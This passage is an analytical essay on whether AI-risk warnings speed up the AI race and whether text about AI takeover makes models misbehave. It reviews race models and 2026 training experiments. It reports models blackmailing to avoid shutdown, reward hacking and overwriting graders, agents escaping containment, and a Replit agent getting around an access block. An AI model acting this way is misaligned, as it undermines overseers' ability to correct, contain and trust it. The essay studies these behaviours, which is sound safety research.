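Companies whose leaders dismissed the danger spent heavily too. In 2016 Mark Zuckerberg called Musk's fears "hysterical", and Facebook (now Meta) went on to build one of the world's largest AI operations. When Anthropic sold shares in 2026, it seems to have played down the danger in its prospectus, which suggests it didn't think fear attracted buyers.

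A successful product can attract competitors. In an email quoted by Willison (2026), Altman told OpenAI's board on 1 October 2022 that he wanted to release a model people could run on their own computers. He thought this would discourage others from releasing similar models and make it "harder for new efforts to get funded". Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT, and investors put large sums into new AI projects.

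The advertising theory has better evidence for recruitment. When OpenAI's founders were drafting their launch announcement, Musk wrote that "the whole point of this release is to attract top talent". In his draft, he stressed benefit to humanity and freedom from the need to make a profit, and admitted that the pay was low. About an hour before the announcement, Altman told Musk that everyone felt great and was saying that DeepMind's offers didn't have "do the right thing" on their side. The announcement advertised a good cause rather than a catastrophe, but the cause appealed to people partly because they thought AI could go badly wrong. A few dozen excellent researchers mattered more to a lab in 2015 than another few million dollars, so attracting them this way may have sped up the race considerably.

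### When rivals race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of a race between n teams of AI developers. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is c − s, so precautions slow it down, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

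A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if another team's AI works, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ, and winning rather than losing is worth s × e. But it would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of disaster. The teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at

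s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if that comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both mean fewer precautions. A larger μ means more, because skill then decides the race and a team gains little by being reckless.

If each team knows its own capability, weak teams cut their precautions most, since they would rarely win otherwise. If everyone knows everything, the leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by e, so a leader with a rival close behind takes very few precautions. With μ = 2, the formulas give these chances of disaster:

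| Teams | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 0.1 | 0% | 3% | 12% |

Surprisingly, knowing about capabilities makes the race more dangerous. Risk is lowest in every row when teams don't know anyone's capability, including their own, and more generally this ignorance is never worse than knowledge. It depends on μ and e whether teams are safer knowing only their own capability or everyone's. Extra teams usually add risk too, except when teams know only their own capability and skill matters a lot. In that case, a larger field is less likely to have a weak, reckless winner.

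Asking developers to publish more has a drawback, because a detailed report on a model's dangerous abilities also shows rivals how far ahead its developer is. But Armstrong and colleagues note that secrecy makes it harder for teams to trust each other and reach agreements. Evaluators who work inside a company and report to a regulator might avoid some of this problem, because the regulator could learn about a model without every competitor doing so.

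The teams in the model already fully understand the danger and race anyway, so a warning could change the result only by changing another factor. It could add teams, as it did in 2015, or raise enmity, if a government concludes that a hostile country's AI would be as bad as no future at all. It could also lower enmity. Someone who comes to believe that a takeover would be vastly worse than a competitor's success should have an e close to zero, which brings the risk in the last row of the table down to 12% or less. Whether warnings make the race worse therefore depends a lot on whether they make people worry more about an AI takeover or about a competitor building advanced AI first.

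The model is much simpler than a real race. In the model, one team wins and only its precautions matter, but in reality a losing team can still cause a disaster later. The model also treats all safety work as slowing a team down, although some of it makes products better. Teams in the model all dislike each other equally, choose once and never react to events, and no government can fine them. Armstrong and colleagues offer no data, so the model shows how racing could follow from sensible choices, and the percentages in the table are not forecasts.

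There is some evidence that developers behave this way. In a February 2016 email in the *OpenAI Email Archives*, Musk wrote that DeepMind's chance of creating "a deep mind" would probably pass 10% within two or three years. He added that it was far better to overestimate competitors than to underestimate them. That is sensible advice for winning a race, but if every competitor follows it, all of them will cut more corners than the real gap between them requires.

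Altman's comparison with the Manhattan Project fits better than he may have intended. In 1939 Albert Einstein signed a letter warning President Roosevelt that a new kind of bomb might be possible and hinting that Germany was interested. Fear of a German bomb drove the American project, but Germany never came close to building one. When this became clear in late 1944, Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience.

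Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race could encourage developers to neglect safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They wanted researchers to describe AI in terms that encourage cooperation. The argument is plausible, especially for governments, which often know little about each other's progress beyond what they hear. But Google and OpenAI would have competed for customers in 2023 even if nobody had called it a race.

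### Safety work that lets AI grow more powerful

In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk. It will help her climb higher but won't stop her falling, so she will break her neck instead of her ankle. A decent bystander should refuse to give it to her.

They argue that AI safety work may be like the chalk. They define a failure as an event directly responsible for at least 10,000 deaths. If such a failure is certain, failures get worse as AI gets more powerful, and safety work postpones the first failure until AI is more powerful, then safety work makes things worse. They present this as a puzzle, in which reasonable premises lead to a conclusion hardly anyone accepts, but they think it is hard to escape.

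One objection is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues answer that every safeguard depends on fallible people and devices, and that near-perfect safety requires great precision, which destruction does not. Even if AI helps both equally, a single lapse is enough for disaster. Another objection is that people could limit the damage when safety fails. The researchers reply that measures to limit damage have the same weaknesses as other safeguards, and that undoing harm is often harder than preventing it.

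A third objection is that people learn from failures. One reply is that if chalk is a mistake on one climb, it is a mistake on every climb. But a climber who breaks an ankle may take up another hobby, and a society that suffers one AI disaster may regulate the technology strictly enough to avoid the next. Cappelen and colleagues call it somewhat naive to hope that people would stop for good after a worse fall, but admit that they have no decisive argument against this hope.

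The argument depends largely on the premise that failure is certain, which doesn't follow from the risk never reaching zero. If the chance of a first serious failure is 10% every year, the chance of at least one in 50 years is over 99%. But if safety work halves the annual chance each year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the chance that a failure ever happens is only about 19%. Cappelen and colleagues give general reasons to doubt that safety can improve that fast, but no evidence about the actual rate.

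The argument can still hold without that premise. If safety work cut the chance of a failure from 100% to 19% but made the failure ten times as bad, the expected damage would nearly double. This problem is especially serious for takeover, because people can switch off a weak system that fails but not a strong enough one.

The argument also assumes that the climber uses the chalk to go higher, but a bystander could offer it on condition that she stops at ten feet. Similarly, limits on capability, or rules that halt training beyond a threshold, keep AI from becoming more powerful rather than postponing a failure until it is. Cappelen and colleagues say that their conclusion might support banning some AI research. The argument is therefore stronger against safety work that developers treat as permission to continue than against pacing.

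Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the best example of safety work that also sped up the race. People compare a model's answers, and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Paul Christiano, Legg and Amodei, published an influential version in 2017, hoping to make AI systems pursue what people want. OpenAI later used the method to make ChatGPT helpful and mostly polite, which helped make it popular and so sped up the race. Christiano argued in 2023 that the method had little effect on AI's commercial progress, because simpler methods would have worked nearly as well. He had a stake in the question, but he is probably right that somebody would have made a usable chatbot fairly soon.

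In a smaller example, Anthropic's stricter protections in May 2025 let it release Claude Opus 4 despite its worries about biological weapons. That doesn't mean the protections made things worse. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman claimed that American drivers had cancelled the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously, but later research has mostly found that riskier driving cancels only part of the benefit.

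The break-in at Hugging Face gives some support to both sides. If OpenAI had contained its agents properly in July 2026, they would not have escaped, and the first serious escape might have come a year later from much more capable agents. But OpenAI also learned from the early escape, and it tightened its monitoring and postponed its largest training run. Developers can look for such failures deliberately in tests where a mistake harms nobody, though OpenAI thought its July test was one of these.

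## Whether writing about AI takeover makes AI systems behave worse

Warnings about AI takeover might affect AI systems directly, as well as the people who build them. Developers train language models on public text, which includes many stories and papers about AI that deceives or rebels. If that text makes models more likely to deceive or rebel, warning about a takeover could help cause one. The researcher Alex Turner called this danger "self-fulfilling misalignment" in a 2025 essay.

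In experiments, training on text about badly behaved AI has made models behave worse, but the effect is usually modest, and later training tends to weaken or remove it. Text about well-behaved AI has changed models more.

### How a story could change a model

During pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word in a large amount of text, which requires learning how different kinds of character usually behave. For example, butlers in novels are polite, and AIs in novels often lie to their makers or refuse to be switched off. The developer then has the model write an AI assistant's replies. If the model's predictions of those replies draw on the AIs in its training text, it may lie where a fictional AI would.

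Post-training, the later stages of training in which developers reward helpful and honest answers, is supposed to prevent this. But developers can't cover every situation, and in situations they miss, a model may fall back on patterns from pretraining.

Anthropic thinks writing about AI takeover worsened the behavior of its Claude 4 models, which sometimes blackmailed an engineer in a fictional test to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teaching Claude Why* that nearly all the safety training at the time consisted of ordinary chat, while the test had the model acting on its own with tools such as email. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse when the AI in the scenario wasn't named Claude. The safety training had apparently improved the character called Claude more than it improved the model's idea of how AIs behave.

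Ars Technica's *Anthropic blames dystopian sci-fi for training AI models to act “evil”* (2026) quotes Anthropic as blaming "internet text that portrays AI as evil and interested in self-preservation". The evidence is indirect. Kutasov and colleagues write that the model "most likely" learned its expectations from science fiction, but they didn't test this by training a model without it. They showed that adding stories about good AI reduced the blackmail, but this doesn't prove that stories about bad AI caused it, because a remedy can work without reversing the original cause.

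Gaps in post-training matter especially for takeover, because a developer can't offer a model a real chance to seize power and then train it to decline. According to *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic also worries that the problem could get far worse once models start to classify themselves as superhuman AIs, since the superhuman AIs in their training text seem to behave much worse than the ordinary ones.

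### Adding and removing text

Anthropic ran an early test of this with reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating instead of doing what the user wanted. In *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, Hu, Wright and colleagues generated one set of fake documents describing Claude as prone to reward hacking and another describing a Claude that never did it, with no demonstrations in either set. They then continued training several models on about 150 million tokens (words or parts of words) of the first set or 92 million of the second. In the largest of a series of models, reward hacking rose from 4.7% to 9.1% of answers after training on the first set and fell to 3.5% after training on the second. A separate model, Claude Haiku, followed the same pattern. But every document was about one named model and one bad habit, which made the training material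 far more concentrated than anything on the internet.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) came closer to real conditions by training models from scratch. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, and learned from about 550 billion tokens. Only the text about AI varied between models. The researchers then gave each model 4,174 scenarios with two possible actions each. In one, based on a story about AI takeover called *AI 2027*, the model is designing its successor and can make it loyal to the developers' goals or secretly loyal to the model's own. The figures below show how often each model chose the bad action before any post-training. The researchers wrote their extra documents to match the article questions and held back the textbook questions to test whether the effects would spread.

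| Training text | Questions from articles | Questions from a textbook |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| About 1% extra text on badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% |
| About 1% extra text on well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% |

The model trained on the extra bad text chose the bad action about half the time, as it would have by choosing at random. That is a poor result, but it doesn't show a preference for bad actions. The extra text was about as long as 50,000 novels, and it raised the rate of bad choices by six percentage points on one set of questions and not at all on the other.

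The result of removing text is more worrying, because it concerns things people actually wrote. But the filter removed 9.3% of the pretraining data, including general discussion of AI and stories about other hostile non-human minds, so we can't tell how much of the improvement came from removing warnings about takeover. Training each model took about 20,000 hours on an advanced chip, so Tice and colleagues didn't repeat the runs to see how much the results vary by chance.

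### Whether the effects survive later training

In the experiments by Hu and colleagues, realistic post-training removed the worst effects. A few models tried to overwrite the program that graded their code before post-training, but almost none did afterwards. Under one training method, deceptive reasoning remained slightly more common, at 1.5% compared with 0.1%. Small increases in milder reward hacking also remained, though some of these could be due to chance.

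The effect of the good text lasted better. Tice and colleagues gave their models identical post-training and instructed them to be helpful, harmless and honest. The model trained on extra text about good AI then chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the ordinary model. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad text throughout also behaved better than the ordinary one. Perhaps post-training can correct a fault more easily if the model has already learned a clear representation of it. Bad text did have a lasting effect when the researchers added it only near the end of training, but the internet's stories about AI are spread throughout the training data.

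These findings are unsettled. An earlier draft of *Alignment Pretraining* reported a rise from 41% to 61% after adding bad text late in training. It also claimed that harmless further training, such as coding practice, could bring back suppressed misbehaviour. The researchers withdrew that claim after testing it with about a hundred times as much data, and admitted they had been "mostly reading tea leaves".

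OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, describes a later test of the same kind of documents on a much more capable model, similar to its o4-mini. OpenAI trained one copy on 340 million tokens about good AI, another on the same amount about bad AI, and a third on neither. It then trained all three in reasoning, but not in safety. On the original two-choice questions, the copies still differed in the expected order, but by smaller margins. In more realistic conversations, the copies trained on good and bad AI did not differ consistently, and both did at least as well as the third. When the models worked as agents, all three had about the same average scores. OpenAI suggests that either kind of document may make the subject more familiar to a model, which then learns good behaviour faster. If so, even writing about bad AI might help a little.

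A small amount of direct training can also override a large amount of background text. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) uses an invented world in which a model assigns crews to trading ships, either by following a charter of rules or by picking the cheapest crew. After training on 190 million tokens of documents about the charter, and on 8,192 practice examples that fitted both motives, one large model followed the charter 90% of the time. When the researchers repeated the practice stage with 164 of the examples changed to favour profit, the model followed the charter 13% of the time. In conversation, it still endorsed the charter about as often as before. The experiment used text describing good behaviour, but text describing bad behaviour is probably just as easy to override.

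Kutasov and colleagues found that the benefits of good documents lasted through reinforcement learning and added to its effects. This fits the other results, because their reinforcement learning rewarded harmless behaviour and so pushed in the same direction as the documents. The effects of text seem to last when later training reinforces them, fade when it is about something else, and be overridden when it conflicts with them. If that pattern holds, stories about evil AI should matter most where safety training is missing.

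### Teaching a behaviour or bringing it forward

A text may teach a model a behaviour it would never have shown otherwise, or it may only make a behaviour appear earlier that training would have produced anyway. Suppose a developer trains two models on tasks that reward cheating, and only one has seen documents about cheating. After ten rounds of training, that model cheats on 80% of tasks and the other on 10%, but after 100 rounds both cheat on 95%. A researcher who stopped after ten rounds would wrongly conclude that the documents had taught the model to cheat.

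In an experiment close to this one, Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained a model with 70 billion parameters on about 200 million tokens of documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. They then gave it coding problems with faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating. In nearly every run, the model was cheating within 10 to 15 steps. Without the documents, models took longer and some never learned to cheat, but those that did ended up cheating almost every time, so the documents' effect was partly to make cheating start sooner.

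The researchers had hoped that a model that considered cheating acceptable wouldn't misbehave in other ways after learning to cheat. Instead, the models given documents praising cheating scored worse on tests of other misconduct, such as blackmail and framing a colleague. This result provides little evidence about the effect of warnings, because the documents endorsed cheating.

The effect of not writing about AI takeover depends on whether an AI would need to get the idea from us. A capable enough system could work out that power is useful even if nobody had written about it, in which case silence would at most delay the first attempt, possibly until the system was more likely to succeed. But if a system would resist being switched off only because it had read stories about AIs doing so, silence could prevent an attempt altogether. No experiment can settle this yet, because none of the models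 tested could carry out a takeover.

### Why the AI Futures Project isn't worried

Some readers of the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* told the group that publishing such a scenario could help bring it about. The group's *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy* replies that post-training shapes a model much more than pretraining does. Claude mostly behaves like the assistant Anthropic trained it to be, and hardly ever like the Terminator. The group expects post-training to matter even more in future, and thinks the danger comes from there. It gives the example of a coding agent at the software company Replit that edited a file it had been told not to edit, then looked for ways around the block when Replit cut off its access. Training that rewards finishing tasks by any means could produce this behavior even if the model hadn't picked it up from science fiction.

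The AI Futures Project also points out that realistic post-training removed most of the effect found by Hu and colleagues, and that one more story would make little difference. If the problem proves serious, developers can clean their training data, which is much easier than persuading everyone to stop talking about AI. Stories about well-behaved AI should also improve its behaviour if stories about badly behaved AI worsen it. Finally, anyone who switches on a superintelligence has already failed if they are relying on hope that odd details of its pretraining don't affect its behaviour.

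The group has a stake in the answer because it writes scenarios, and its post doesn't discuss any of the 2026 experiments. Those experiments mostly support the post's position, except that the amount of post-training matters less than whether it covers the situation a model is in. Claude 4 had plenty of safety training and still resorted to blackmail in a kind of situation the training had missed. The argument about having already failed is also too hasty, because a company under pressure from rivals might switch on a system it doesn't understand. Everyone else would then have good reason to care about the details of that system's pretraining.

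### What developers can do

When Tice and colleagues filtered out text about AI, their model's average score on general ability tests after post-training was only slightly lower, at 48% instead of 49%. The bigger drawback is that the model knows little about AI, which would make it a poor assistant for safety researchers, among others. A narrower filter could remove only the most harmful material, such as detailed descriptions of how developers monitor a model's reasoning. In their account of how Anthropic improved its models, Kutasov and colleagues don't mention filtering out stories about bad AI.

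Adding text about well-behaved AI worked much better than filtering out text about badly behaved AI, and filtering made little difference once the good text was added. Adding the text lowered scores on the same ability tests by two to four percentage points. Developers would need to change little of the training process, because adding the documents in the last 1% of training produced most of the benefit.

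Anthropic reports using this method. In its experiments, a large set of documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of the values it wants Claude to have) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. Kutasov and colleagues say the company has applied the techniques in their paper to every production model since Claude Opus 4.5, but they don't claim the techniques would stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

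Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* describes similar research on Gemini 3 Flash, but doesn't say that the company uses the method in its products. Training on documents about a well-behaved Gemini improved results on most safety tests. But the team spent many weeks without success and often damaged the model's general abilities.

The charter experiment showed that a model can also learn to sound good without behaving well, which would falsely reassure developers who judged it by its conversation. *Alignment pretraining could backfire* suggests that added text could cause sneakier failures if a capable model can recall the documents and reason about why they were included, though its author calls the evidence weak.

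Better post-training may be the most efficient remedy. Kutasov and colleagues reduced misbehaviour on their tests to around 1% with only 3 million tokens of conversations in which Claude advises a user on an ethical dilemma. Training on scenarios that closely resembled the tests took about 28 times as much text to achieve the same result. Post-training can also work together with earlier training on documents about a model's intended values. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found in *Model Spec Midtraining* that two models with identical alignment training could adopt different values, depending on which of these documents they had been trained on beforehand.

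### Should people write less about takeover?

Most writers don't make AI systems behave measurably worse by writing about AI takeover. Removing most text about AI from the training data of a small model with no post-training lowered its rate of bad choices by 14 percentage points. If the effect is proportional, a writer responsible for a millionth of that text could lower the rate by 0.000014 points by stopping. Even a slight chance that her work leads a developer or legislator to take more care should outweigh that.

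The people most likely to stop writing about AI takeover are those who worry about AI safety, while screenwriters would carry on. Future models would then train on just as many stories about murderous robots and on fewer discussions of how to prevent a takeover. Silence would also hinder the remedy, because the documents that worked best for Tice and colleagues often have to describe a bad action in order to show an AI considering and rejecting it.

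The opposite advice, that people should write more stories about good AI, isn't much better supported. Tice and colleagues also tested classic fiction rewritten to include a kind AI, such as a *Huckleberry Finn* with a steadfast AI companion, but it had far less effect than their targeted documents. The stories that worked for Anthropic explained the AI's reasons for behaving well, and the company generated them itself. Developers can produce millions of such documents, so they don't need novelists to write more optimistic stories.

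The case for restraint is stronger for a few kinds of detail. *Consider keeping your threat models private* recommends limiting public discussion of AI threats that are especially new, hard to think of or catastrophic, and sharing the rest. The argument that one more text makes little difference to training fails for a truly new idea, because there are not many similar texts already. A researcher who discovers a way for a model to evade a particular company's monitoring should probably tell the company before publishing it. A researcher who publishes thousands of transcripts of a model misbehaving can include a marker that lets developers find them and leave them out of training.
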